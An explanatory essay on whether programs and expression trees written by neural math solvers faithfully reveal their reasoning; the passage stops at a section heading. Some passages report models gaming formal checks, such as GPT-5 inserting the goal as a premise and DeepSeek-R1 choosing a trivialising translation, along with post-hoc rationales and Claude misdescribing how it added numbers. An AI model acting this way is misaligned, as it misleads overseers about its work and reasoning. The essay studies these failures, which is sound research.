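# Do Generated Expression Trees Show How a Neural Math Solver Reasons?

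## Expression trees, and what it means for one to explain a solver

A math word problem is a short story with some numbers in it and a question whose answer the reader has to calculate. Researchers have built computer systems to solve them since the 1960s. Many recent systems use a neural network that writes a calculation instead of an answer. The calculation may be an expression tree, which has numbers at its leaves and an operation at each inner node, or it may be a few lines of Python code. Either way it is a program, a sequence of steps that deterministic software called an interpreter then executes to get the result.

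People can read such a program, and researchers often count that as a way of seeing how the network reasons. *Towards Tractable Mathematical Reasoning* (2021), a survey of the field, argues that the black-box structure of neural models makes them harder to interpret, and that "generating intermediate expression trees helps understand models' reasoning ability better" than predicting the answer directly. That may well be true of some solvers. But a reader of the tree sees only the calculation that the interpreter performs, which is easy to confuse with the computation the network used to come up with it.

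### The pen problem

If a shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens and sells 10 of the pens, the number left is (3 × 12) − 10. Drawn as a tree, this calculation has a minus sign at the top, called the root. The left branch leads to a multiplication sign, which branches to 3 and 12, and the right branch leads to 10.

Roy and Roth (2015), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, define the value of such a tree recursively. The value of a leaf is its number. The value of any other node is the result of applying its operation to the values of its left and right children, in that order (which matters for subtraction and division). The value of the root is the answer. In the pens example, the root's left child is the multiplication, whose own children are leaves, so its value is 3 × 12 = 36. The right child is a leaf with the value 10. The root subtracts, so its value is 36 − 10 = 26. The interpreter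 does only this arithmetic and uses no information about the shop or the pens.

So everything that requires understanding the story has to happen earlier, when the solver translates the problem text into the program. Even in schoolbook examples, this takes more than picking operations. In a problem from Roy and Roth, Gwen puts 9 books on each shelf, has 2 types of books, and fills 3 shelves with mysteries and 5 with picture books. The solution, (3 + 5) × 9 = 72, does not use the 2. *Foundation of Intelligence*, a review of the field by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives an example in which the text leaves out a number the solution needs. A babysitter earns $12 an hour and works 50 minutes, which gives 12 / 60 × 50 = 10. The solver has to supply the 60.

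Different trees can also produce the same number. Roy and Roth show two for (3 × 5) + 7 − 8 − 9, and they had to choose a standard form because the operation that joins the 5 to the 8 is addition in one tree and subtraction in the other. In the pen problem, someone might picture the shop opening one box, selling 10 pens from it, and keeping the remaining 2 plus two full boxes, which gives (12 − 10) + (2 × 12), also 26. A person who worked it out that way could still write (3 × 12) − 10 on the answer sheet because it looks tidier, and a reader couldn't tell from the sheet.

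*The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the history of math word problem solvers into three stages. Hand-written rules dominated from the 1960s, when a system called STUDENT appeared, until about 2010. Statistical methods followed, including Roy and Roth's, and then deep learning. According to the review by Huang and colleagues, neural networks trained specially for word problems mostly write expressions, while large language models often write a rationale in words. Language models can also write code, in which case an interpreter again computes the answer.

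### Three links from the problem to the reported answer

Getting from a problem to the answer a user sees takes up to three steps. The network turns the problem into a program, the interpreter runs the program to produce a result, and a final step turns that result into the reported answer. Solvers differ a good deal in this final step.

Many tree solvers get their answer by evaluating the expression tree. *Solving Machine Learning Problems* (2021) describes a typical arrangement, in which a tree decoder (the part of a network that builds the tree) produces the tree, and the system evaluates it and returns the value. If the tree for the pens evaluates to 26, the system returns 26.

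A language model with access to a code interpreter works differently. *From Proof to Program* (2025) deals with solutions in which reasoning alternates with calls to a Python interpreter and their outputs, and the model states its final answer only at the end. The interpreter's 26 comes back as text, which the network reads with the rest of the text before writing a reply. The reply will usually be 26, but the set-up doesn't guarantee it. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) uses the label "Tool Ignored" for one kind of failure at this step. Its prompt for detecting such cases lists the model's final answer separately from the question of whether the code returned a correct result.

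A match between the interpreter's result and the model's answer doesn't show whether the model used that result. If both are 26, the model may have copied the interpreter's result, or it may have got 26 another way and would have reported it whatever the interpreter returned.

The interpreter's step is the only one anyone can check line by line. Doubts about what a program explains concern the steps before and after it, which a neural network performs.

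### Faithful, plausible, post-hoc

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the output.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a clear example of a correct method that doesn't explain how a model got its answer. The researchers studied how Claude, the company's model, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and another computing its exact last digit, which combine to give 95. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it instead described the school method of carrying the 1.

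Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a solver writes 3 × (12 − 10) = 6 for the pens. The answer is wrong, but the tree could still be a faithful account if the network did treat the sale as 10 pens out of every box. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg say a test of faithfulness should not use correct answers provided by humans. They also rule out human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. They regard "inherently interpretable", a phrase that fits tree-writing solvers fairly well, as a claim that someone still has to verify.

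They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies. They want faithfulness judged by degree, and the degree may vary with the model, the task or even the region of inputs. A solver's trees might track its computation closely on two-step problems and hardly at all on longer ones, in which case there would be no single answer to whether the trees are faithful.

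A post-hoc explanation is one produced after some other process has already settled the result. For solvers this can mean two rather different things.

Saying that a tree explains a solver can mean that a separate module annotates a finished solution. One component outputs 26, and another, trained on explanations that people wrote, generates a tree from the problem to accompany that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe such a "generator" for explanations in text and note that nothing guarantees its faithfulness. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) contrast their own solver with this kind of explanation. Their network writes instructions, executing them produces a worked solution, and the system chooses an answer only afterwards. They call the worked solution "a more faithful representation of the steps used in computing the answer", which is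 fair when the comparison is with an annotating module.

A single network may instead have already settled on 26 and written a program to fit. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) calls this post-hoc reasoning when it happens in chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out in words before its answer. In a program, it is easy to spot if the network writes a single line that prints a hard-coded 26. It is harder to spot if the network writes (3 × 12) − 10 because it comes to 26. The interpreter would still calculate 26 from that expression, and every step would be valid, but it would be a mistake to infer that the network had found 26 by multiplying and then subtracting.

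### What is in question

An early tree solver outputs an expression tree and gets its answer by evaluating that tree. It is therefore true that the solver answered 26 because it evaluated (3 × 12) − 10. The tree doesn't show how the network chose it over 3 × (12 − 10) or 3 + 12 + 10. The network would produce the same tree whether it had represented the boxes, their contents and the sale, or had only learned from its training problems that "boxes of" tends to go with multiplication and "sells" with subtraction.

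Roy and Roth's system, which predates the neural solvers, shows that a tree can leave out much of how it was chosen, even when the method is fully known. One classifier scored the possible operations for each pair of numbers, another scored whether each number was relevant, and a search built the best-scoring tree. The search also rejected any tree that gave a negative result and, for "how many" questions, any that gave a fraction. The system's choice of tree therefore depended partly on the tree's value, which a reader could not tell from the finished tree.

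Large language models add a further difficulty, because the network may contain the answer before it contains the program. Researchers can check for this using the network's activations, the long lists of numbers it passes from layer to layer as it processes an input. Activations differ for every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier, to read a particular piece of information from them.

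Language models can solve some word problems without writing out any steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters solved 23.1% of problems this way in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and one with 32 billion solved 39.9%. A model doesn't need to write a program to answer problems like those, but these results don't show whether it still works out the answer before writing one.

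Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict the final yes-or-no answers of five small models, using activations from the last point before each model began its chain of thought. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes scored above 0.9 on most tasks. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the opposite answer, the models often switched answers and wrote reasoning to match. One model justified its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But on logical deduction, where writing out the steps helped most, the probes scored only 0.69 to 0.88.

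A word problem with several steps probably has more in common with logical deduction than with sports trivia, and other studies support this. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (*Reasoning Theater*, 2026) could read the final answers of two large reasoning models early on for questions that mostly need recall, but on graduate-level science questions the answer emerged gradually as the models wrote. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (*Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, 2024) found that in multi-step arithmetic, models compute the answer while they write the steps rather than beforehand. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, 2026) interrupted a small model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer at once. Its answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, but that figure averages over quite different tasks, including choosing a tool from a list,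 where the model hardly ever changed its choice.

A model may decide whether to use a tool even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could in some cases predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool. A model could similarly be committed to writing a program for the pens problem without having worked out either 26 or the tree.

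The solver could also have what it needs to write the tree without having computed the 26. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, studied an 80-layer language model on word problems. They report that the model has a plan of operations by layer 36, that the problem's numbers enter at layer 40, and that the answer forms only after that. A program needs only the plan and the numbers, because the interpreter can compute the answer. Qu and Gomes also note that a correct formula is one of many equivalent forms and that the model may plan in a different one. In the pens problem, for example, it might count the pens in the opened box and the two full ones.

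Information can be readable from a network's activations even if the network doesn't use it. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing one part of a process, holding the rest fixed, and observing the result. When Claude was naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Anthropic's researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California. The answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, so Claude had been using the intermediate step. The same kind of test works outside the network. If we change the 10 in the pen program to 11 and leave the story alone, the interpreter returns 25. If the model still gives 26, its answer did not depend on the program.

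We can ask two questions about a program that a solver has written. The first is whether the reported answer depends on the program. The second is whether the program's numbers, operations and their order match intermediate states that the network went through, and used, in getting from the problem to the program. For an early tree solver, the answer to the first question is yes by construction. For a language model, both questions are open, and the answer can be yes to one and no to the other. A model might choose the program by matching keywords, then copy the interpreter's 26 into its reply. Or it might work through the boxes and the sale internally, write a tree that follows that work exactly, and then give an answer that doesn't depend on the interpreter's output.

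## How a solver generates a tree or a program

Quite different kinds of neural network can produce (3 × 12) − 10 from the pen problem. They differ in which part of the expression they write first, what information the network has at each point, and how the system picks the version it displays. A reader can't work out most of this from the finished program alone.

### MathQA: one token at a time

Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, treated solving as a kind of translation, from an English word problem into a program. Each step of the program is an operation with a list of arguments. An argument can be a number from the problem, a constant such as π, or the result of an earlier step. The program for the pens would be:

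multiply(n0, n1), subtract(#0, n2)

Here n0, n1 and n2 stand for the first, second and third numbers in the problem (3, 12 and 10), and #0 stands for the result of the first step.

The MathQA dataset has 37,200 multiple-choice problems with programs written in a language of 58 operations. The problems come from AQuA, an earlier collection at the level of graduate admissions tests. Crowd workers built the programs by choosing operations and arguments from lists, while the annotation software calculated each result. The software accepted a program only if it used some of the problem's numbers and its result was very close to the correct answer. Three validators then judged whether the program fitted the problem, and at least two had to approve it. The validation accuracy for these human annotations was 94.64%. The best version of the model answered 54.2% of the test problems correctly, compared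 with the 20% expected from guessing.

The researchers also tried showing the workers the final answers or worked explanations. The workers mostly used these to "artificially build an operation program without reading the problem", so people, too, can fit a program to a known answer.

The model consists of an encoder, which reads the problem, and a decoder, which writes the program. The encoder goes through the words in both directions and produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The decoder then writes one token at a time, a token being a single operation or argument. Before each token, a mechanism called attention gives every word of the problem a weight and adds up the word vectors in those proportions. When the decoder is about to write the second operation, for example, most of the weight might fall on "sells". From this weighted sum, the previous token and its own running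 state, the decoder calculates a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of the whole program is the product of these:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)$$

In this formula, x is the problem, y is the program, N is its number of tokens, y_i is its i-th token, and y_<i is the sequence of tokens already written. The pen program has six tokens (multiply, n0, n1, subtract, #0, n2). If the decoder gave each of them a probability of 0.9, the whole program would have a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotated programs more probable, but it doesn't constrain how the network arrives at the right tokens.

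The network doesn't need to calculate 36 or 26 to do this. The token #0 only labels the result of the first step, whatever its value, and the interpreter doesn't run anything until the program is complete.

The program shows the operations, their arguments and the order of the steps. It doesn't show why the solver chose them, even when the researchers built in one of the reasons. The version that scored 54.2% first assigns each problem to a field, such as geometry or physics, by counting phrases typical of that field, then uses a separate set of decoder weights for each field. It classified a question about the thickness of a cistern's floor as physics instead of geometry because the text contained units such as litres and centimetres. The phrase count affects every token the decoder writes, but a reader couldn't learn of it from the program.

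The decoder uses beam search to keep 100 candidate programs. The system executes them, compares their results with the multiple-choice options, and prefers a program whose result is close to an option, so it may display a program other than the one the network rated most probable.

Suppose the options for the pens are 6, 16, 26, 36 and 40, and the network's highest-rated program is multiply(n0, n1), add(#0, n2). This gives 46, which isn't an option. If the second candidate subtracts instead, it gives 26, and the system displays that one. The network rated addition as more likely, but a reader who saw only the displayed program would naturally conclude that it had taken "sells" to mean subtraction. The rule doesn't guarantee a right answer, since 3 × (12 − 10) = 6 would also have passed. The system therefore chooses the displayed program partly for its answer, much as Roy and Roth's search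 threw out trees with negative values. The network still generates each candidate without access to its value, and the selection happens outside the network, in ordinary code that researchers can inspect or switch off.

### From the root down

MathQA's decoder writes the steps in the order in which the interpreter will carry them out. Xie and Sun (2019), in *A Goal-Driven Tree-Structured Neural Model for Math Word Problems*, blamed the poor results of left-to-right solvers on the lack of a goal, which people solving problems usually start from. Their solver, GTS, begins with the root of the tree. It gives every node a goal, in the form of a vector, and predicts the node's symbol from that goal. For the pens it would go like this:

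1. The encoder's summary of the problem becomes the goal of the root. The network predicts a minus sign.
2. A minus sign needs something on each side, so the network derives a sub-goal for the left branch. There it predicts a multiplication sign.
3. The multiplication needs two branches as well. The network predicts 3 for the left one. A number fulfils its goal, so that branch ends, and the network predicts 12 for the right one.
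4. The left side of the tree is now complete. The network condenses it into a vector, called a subtree embedding, and uses this along with the root's goal to derive the sub-goal on the right. It predicts 10, and no places remain empty.

The symbols come out in the order −, ×, 3, 12, 10.

The solver's goals are vectors, and putting them into words is a human interpretation that helps explain the design. In Huang and colleagues' babysitting problem, the root's goal is worded as "How much did she earn in total?" and the sub-goals as how much she earned per minute and how many minutes she worked. For the pens, the root's goal would be the number of pens left, and the sub-goals would be the number the shop had and the number it sold. But training checks only whether each vector leads to the right symbol, and the root's vector could do that by encoding little more than the words "how many are left".

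GTS also works partly bottom-up, because the subtree embedding in step 4 carries information upwards from a finished part of the tree. This embedding represents the expression 3 × 12 rather than its value, 36. On Math23K, a set of about 23,000 Chinese school problems, Xie and Sun report 74.3% accuracy with the component that produces these embeddings and 70.0% without it.

Later solvers, such as the one in *Heterogeneous Line Graph Transformer for Math Word Problems* (2022), combined this decoder with their own encoders. The best known is probably Graph2Tree, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Graph-to-Tree Learning for Solving Math Word Problems* (2020). Its encoder uses two graphs. The Quantity Cell Graph links each number to words that a grammatical parser associates with it, so 10 might be linked to "sells" and "pens". The Quantity Comparison Graph has an arrow from each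 larger number to each smaller one. In the pens problem, the arrows run from 12 to 10, from 12 to 3 and from 10 to 3. They are meant to discourage the network from subtracting a larger number from a smaller one. A comparison of sizes may therefore have contributed to a minus sign in one of Graph2Tree's trees, but GTS could produce the same tree without such a graph.

Zhang and colleagues added the comparisons because most solvers of the time replaced the numbers in a problem with placeholders such as n1 and n2. A network that receives only placeholders can't calculate 36, because its input doesn't include the values 3 and 12. The comparison graph restores the numbers' ranking, but a ranking isn't enough to calculate their product. One exception is NumS2T, which encodes numbers digit by digit, according to Huang and colleagues, so its network does have the values. But it still outputs an expression,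 and the interpreter does the arithmetic.

### From the numbers up

Jie, Li and Lu (2022), in *Learning to Reason Deductively*, raise a different objection to root-first solvers, about plausibility rather than faithfulness. In one of their examples, the solution is ((8 × 3 + 3) × (8 × 3 + 3) ÷ 6) + 8. A root-first solver has to begin with the final addition, which they consider counter-intuitive and unhelpful to a human learner.

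Their own solver starts with the numbers and joins two at a time. It first replaces every number with the same placeholder, and a pretrained language model turns each placeholder into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The solver then scores every way of combining two numbers with an operation. For the pens there are three pairs and six operations (subtraction and division each count twice, once in each direction). That makes 18 candidates, leaving aside constants and pairs of a number with itself. The score of a candidate is

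$$s(e_{i,j,op}) = s_q(q_i) + s_q(q_j) + s_e(e_{i,j,op})$$

where the first two terms are scores for the two numbers and the third is a score for the combination. Another term scores whether to stop at this point.

If all goes well, 3 × 12 scores highest, together with a decision to continue. The solver adds it to the list as a fourth quantity, with a vector computed from the vectors of the 3 and the 12. It then updates the vectors of the other numbers to reflect the new quantity and scores all the pairs again. This time (3 × 12) − 10 scores highest, together with a decision to stop.

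The researchers call the component that updates the vectors a "rationalizer" because the new expression could serve as a rationale for the change. Removing it lowers accuracy on Math23K from 85.1% to 77.8%. But the component outputs altered vectors, which people can't read as a rationale.

The finished tree also leaves out how close the decisions were. In one problem, an orchard has 255 apple trees, and planting 35 more pear trees would give it the same number of each. The first step should be 255 − 35. The solver gave this a probability of 0.062 and gave 255 + 35 a probability of 0.068, so it added. Someone who saw only the tree would think the solver had plainly misunderstood the story, when it had rated the two options almost equally likely.

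Values can influence this solver's choices too. One variant rules out any candidate with a negative result, so ordinary software, again outside the network, has to calculate values during the search. With a network called BERT as the encoder, the variant's constraints raised accuracy on a difficult set of problems from 35.3% to 42.3%.

### One tree, several orders

GTS writes the minus sign of the pen tree first and the multiplication sign second. The solver of Jie and colleagues does the reverse. The two trees are identical, so a reader can't tell from the tree what order the network made its decisions in.

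The number of decisions can also differ. For the expression with two copies of 8 × 3 + 3, a root-first solver generates that part twice, while a bottom-up solver can build it once and reuse the result. Both solutions contain it twice when written out in full. Huang and colleagues describe a system with two decoders, one that writes operations before their operands and one that writes them after. The system returns whichever expression has the higher probability. In *An Expression Tree Decoding Strategy for Mathematical Equation Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the solver writes all the parts that don't depend on each other at once. Given one car that drives for 5 hours at 50 km/h and another that drives for 4 hours at 60 km/h, it produces 50 × 5 and 60 × 4 in a single step and combines them in the next.

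The interpreter has to multiply 3 by 12 before it can subtract 10, so "the solver multiplies first" is true of the interpreter in all of these designs. Whether the network also writes the multiplication first depends on the decoder. But the writing order doesn't establish the order in which the network works out the steps, because researchers impose the writing order when they design and train the solver, and the encoder processes the whole problem before the decoder writes anything. When GTS writes its minus sign, its activations may or may not already contain the multiplication.

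### Language models that write Python

Two groups showed in 2022 that a large language model could write programs for word problems without any special training. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, gave the model Codex a prompt with a few example questions, each followed by a Python program. They left the answers out of the examples, because supplying the answer was the interpreter's job. Codex would then write a program for a new question in one go, and the interpreter would run it. For the pens, the result might be:

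```
boxes = 3
pens_per_box = 12
pens_sold = 10
pens_at_start = boxes * pens_per_box
pens_left = pens_at_start - pens_sold
```

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a very similar method. In both cases the model writes one token at a time, each with a probability that depends on the problem and the text so far, so MathQA's formula still applies.

A reader learns more from this program than from a tree because every quantity has a name that links it to the boxes and pens in the problem. The interpreter would run the program just as well if the variables were called a, b and c. But Gao and colleagues found that the model solved fewer problems when the names in the prompt's examples were meaningless, so the names do affect how the network generates code. They may act only as cues, if a line that begins with "pens_at_start" and follows "boxes" and "pens_per_box"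 usually continues with a multiplication.

Comments in a generated program are a less reliable guide to a model's reasoning than they appear. Chen and colleagues noticed that a model working without examples might write its reasoning in comments and neglect the program, so they lowered the probability of the symbol that begins a Python comment. A program from this set-up may therefore lack comments simply because of that adjustment.

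Unlike a solver that reads placeholders, a language model reads the actual digits, so it may have calculated 36, or even 26, by the time it writes the program. Gao and colleagues' results with Codex help to show how often this could have happened. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, the model solved 72.0% when the interpreter ran its code, 23.2% when it had to write the code and work out the result itself, and 19.7% when it had to answer straight away. For at least 48.8% of the problems, then, it could write a program that led to the right answer but couldn't get that answer by working through code on its own. In those cases, the network probably didn't have the answer first and fit the program to it. The evidence is stronger for a harder version of the problems, with numbers of up to seven digits, where direct answers were right only 5.0% of the time and programs 61.2%.

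This argument applies to a model from 2022, and it gets weaker as models get better at arithmetic. It also doesn't cover the roughly one in five problems that Codex could answer directly, which would probably have included the pen problem.

Both groups also tried generating 40 programs for each problem and taking the most common answer, which raised PAL's score on GSM8K from 72.0% to 80.4%. If a system displays one of the 40 programs next to that answer, it has chosen the program for its result, which is a version of MathQA's selection rule.

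Chen and colleagues used the options differently on AQuA, the multiple-choice collection. They ran the program first, then prompted the model again to choose the option closest to the result. In one problem about two trains, the program returns 2.05, the number of hours until the trains meet, and the model has to convert this into a time of day after 11 a.m. The options can't affect which program the system displays here, but the network produces the final answer, and part of the reasoning behind it isn't in the program.

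### Alternating between words and code

Since then, language models have moved from writing a single program to using an interpreter as they go. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, trace how researchers first brought out this behaviour with prompts, then trained models on examples of it, and more recently turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts. Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, describe the usual form of such a solution as a sequence:

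$$\tau = \big(q, (t_i, c_i, o_i)_{i=1}^{N}, a\big)$$

Here q is the problem, a is the final answer, and N is the number of rounds between them. In each round, t is a passage of reasoning in words, c is a block of code, and o is the interpreter's output. Because the model reads each output, a number such as 36 can now enter the network from outside partway through a solution.

It can also appear in the words before any code runs. A model might write that 3 boxes of 12 make 36 pens and that selling 10 leaves 26, then run code that prints 36 − 10. The 36 is a hard-coded constant, so the multiplication is missing from the code, and the interpreter only repeats a subtraction the model has already done. Hwang and colleagues describe both the hard-coding and the redundant check as recurring faults. The model often completes a derivation in words and uses code only to check it. If it makes a mistake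 in the words, it may copy the wrong number into the code, where the interpreter cannot detect the error. At other times the words set out an algorithm step by step and the code just transcribes it.

A reader can at least see these things happen in the full solution, but not in the code alone. The code's role varies. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, found three patterns in an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on competition mathematics. Sometimes the model reasoned its way to a form of the problem that a program could search, sometimes it ran small experiments to test a guess, and sometimes it used code for a tedious calculation. An experiment's output can change what the model does next, so the code does more than check the model's work.

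Training affected where the code appeared. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, this model wrote about 4,000 tokens on average before its first block of code, and used 1.3 rounds of code per problem. Lin and Xu then trained versions with an added incentive to use code early. The first block came after about 1,000 tokens and the number of rounds rose to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same, so the problems didn't require late code. A model may write its program before or after most of its reasoning in words, depending on a training incentive that a reader of the solution doesn't know about.

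Hwang and colleagues went further and trained models to put nearly everything in code. Their models write one short plan in words, followed only by blocks of code and the interpreter's outputs. For the training examples, they kept only correct solutions that had at least three blocks of code and in which the plan took up less than half of the tokens. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They report that 99.2% of the larger model's final answers were grounded in the interpreter's output. Because the plan is short, such a model has less opportunity to write out an answer before it runs any code. It could still calculate one in its activations while writing the plan or the first block, and a reward for correct answers does not discourage this.

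## What executing the program guarantees and what it leaves open

When a solver gets its answer by running a program it wrote, the program can't be a story made up to suit the answer. Researchers often rely on this argument when they call such solvers interpretable. But the argument covers only the interpreter's job of running the program, and it is easily misapplied to the network's job of writing it.

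### The claim

Amini and colleagues made an early version of the claim for MathQA. They argue that readers can "reconstruct the logical hops" behind the output because the network writes a program before the solution is computed. They also wanted every operation and argument to relate to something in the problem or to an earlier step. A person can check this by comparing the program with the problem, but the requirement doesn't constrain how the network produces the program.

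*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) makes the claim most strongly. The paper responds to a fault in ordinary chain of thought, where the answer needn't follow from the reasoning. In one of its examples, a model is asked how many lego sets John still has after a sale. The model calculates several sums of money, gets a total of $200, and then answers 0, a number that appears nowhere in its reasoning.

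Their method rules this out by splitting the work into two stages. In the first, called Translation, a language model turns the question into a mixture of English comments and code. In the second, called Problem Solving, an interpreter runs the code, and its result is the answer. Suppose there are 3 cars in a car park and 2 more arrive. The model breaks the question into subquestions and writes them as comments, noting which earlier subquestions each one depends on and which words in the problem support it. Under each comment it writes a line of code:

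```
n_cars_begin = 3
n_cars_arrive = 2
n_cars_total = n_cars_begin + n_cars_arrive
```

The interpreter returns 5. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the whole chain is "guaranteed to be a faithful model explanation", because the answer comes from executing the code deterministically. *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models, also credits the method with "verifiable faithfulness by construction", but adds that the method doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning.

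In *LOGIC-LM*, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) describe their system's reasoning as faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". A language model translates a logic puzzle into formulas, a deterministic solver draws the conclusion, and a third component turns the solver's output into an answer in words. The condition is sensible for trusting the answer but odd for faithfulness. The formulas entail and explain the solver's conclusion even if the model mistranslated the puzzle, and even a correct translation doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

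### What follows from execution

Let x be the problem, p the program and a the answer. The network performs the translation step T, and the interpreter performs the execution E:

$$p = T(x), \qquad a = E(p)$$

The second equation contains neither x nor T, so once we fix the program, the problem text and the network can't affect the answer. If p is (3 × 12) − 10, then a is 26, whether the story was about pens or eggs and whichever network wrote the program. Ordinary chain of thought lacks this guarantee because the network writes the answer itself and can draw on anything in the prompt or its activations when it does.

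The equations explain how the program p produces the answer, but not how the solver got p from the problem x. Any translation step that turns this x into this p satisfies them.

The same point holds for a language model that samples its programs at random. If θ stands for the network's weights, the probability that the system answers a is

$$P(a \mid x, \theta) = \sum_{p\,:\,E(p)=a} P(p \mid x, \theta)$$

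where the sum runs over all the programs that evaluate to a. Suppose that for the pen problem the network writes (3 × 12) − 10 with probability 0.7, (12 − 10) + (2 × 12) with probability 0.1, and 3 × (12 − 10) with probability 0.2. The system then answers 26 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2. The interpreter determines which programs count towards 26, and the network determines how probable each of them is. The argument from execution has no bearing on those probabilities.

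The guarantee that a = E(p) also requires the system to return exactly what the interpreter computes. In Logic-LM, a language model can word the final answer, and then the equation no longer holds by construction. The same is true when a language model reads the interpreter's output before replying.

### Programs that run but misdescribe the problem

A program can misstate a problem and still run without error. One of Logic-LM's puzzles has five books on a shelf, with the blue book to the right of the yellow one, so the model should write blue_book > yellow_book. Logic-LM feeds error messages back to the model so that it can repair formulas that fail to run, but this would not catch blue_book < yellow_book, which reverses the order and still runs.

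In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) examined how often this kind of mistake goes unnoticed when a solver returns only "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Of 950 translations that language models wrote for 197 problems, 260 produced the same verdict as the reference translation without being logically equivalent to it. The paper also proves that no check based on the verdict alone can catch these mistakes. Such a check gives each translation a score that depends only on its verdict, so it cannot distinguish a right translation from a wrong one with the same verdict.

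An arithmetic answer can take many values, so a wrong program usually returns a wrong number. But it can return the right one by coincidence. If a problem asks how many pens are in 2 boxes of 2 pens, the wrong program 2 + 2 gives 4, and so does the correct program 2 × 2.

A model may even choose a translation because of the result it leads to. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems into Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. In one problem, a premise is about the place of a win and the conclusion is about the event, so a proof needs an extra rule to connect them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that interpreting the premise as about the event "would make the theorem trivial". It translated the premise that way and proved the conclusion, and the checker accepted the proof, which was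 valid for that translation.

This doesn't seem to be the norm. When the models translated and proved in a single pass, Kim and colleagues found no systematic distortion in the translations, and the models tended to report failure instead of forcing a proof. But when the researchers separated the two tasks, GPT-5 added premises of its own 107 times in 909 attempts. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, the added premise was the conclusion it had to prove, which is the logical equivalent of a program that prints a hard-coded 26.

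### Two solvers that write the same program

A correct program can also come from a poor method. One solver might represent 3 boxes with 12 pens in each, combine them into the shop's stock, and remove the 10 pens sold. Another might only match words, multiplying the numbers on either side of "boxes of" and subtracting the remaining number when it finds "sells". Both write (3 × 12) − 10, and the interpreter returns 26 for both. The argument from execution starts from the program, so it applies equally to both solvers.

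Suppose both solvers get a new problem: a shop that sells pens has 3 boxes of 12 and buys 10 more pens. The story-tracking solver writes (3 × 12) + 10, which is 46. The word-matching solver finds "sells" again and writes (3 × 12) − 10. Both solvers produced the same tree for the original problem, so nobody could have predicted this difference from that tree.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do on related inputs. By that standard, the tree has some value. If the shop in the original story had sold 11 pens, both solvers would have written (3 × 12) − 11, as a reader of the tree would expect. But the tree doesn't help a reader predict what happens when the wording changes, which is when the two methods give different results.

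Research on text classifiers ran into a very similar problem. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses systems in which a selector picks words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably received nothing else. This is the argument from execution, with words in place of a program. But the selector may already have classified the text and then passed on words that lead the predictor to the same result. For example, if a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but disappointingly short, the selector could classify the review from the word "Iran" and pass on only "disappointed". The selected word would then explain the predictor's output but not why the selector classified the review as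 it did.

Jacovi and Goldberg also found signs that the pattern of selection can carry information. They trained another network to predict a system's verdicts from only the positions of the selected words. It was up to 69% accurate on a set of film reviews, where chance is 50%, though this doesn't prove that the system's own predictor used the pattern. A math solver is safer in this respect because its interpreter follows fixed, public rules and wasn't trained alongside the network, so the two can't develop a private code. But the network can still reach 26 some other way and then write an expression that evaluates to 26.

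Executing the program doesn't show which tree the network used, either, if it used one at all, because the version in which the shop opens one box also comes to 26. And a program may include steps that the interpreter executes but that don't affect the answer, such as adding the zero in (3 × 12) − 10 + 0 or calculating a quantity that no later line uses.

The guarantee doesn't cover the comments in Faithful Chain-of-Thought, because the interpreter skips them. Lyu and colleagues state in a footnote that they enforced no constraint between the comments and the code in their main experiments. When they removed the comments from the prompt, accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. A user without programming experience will probably ignore the code and rely on the comments, which execution doesn't check.

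### Four criteria for a faithful explanation

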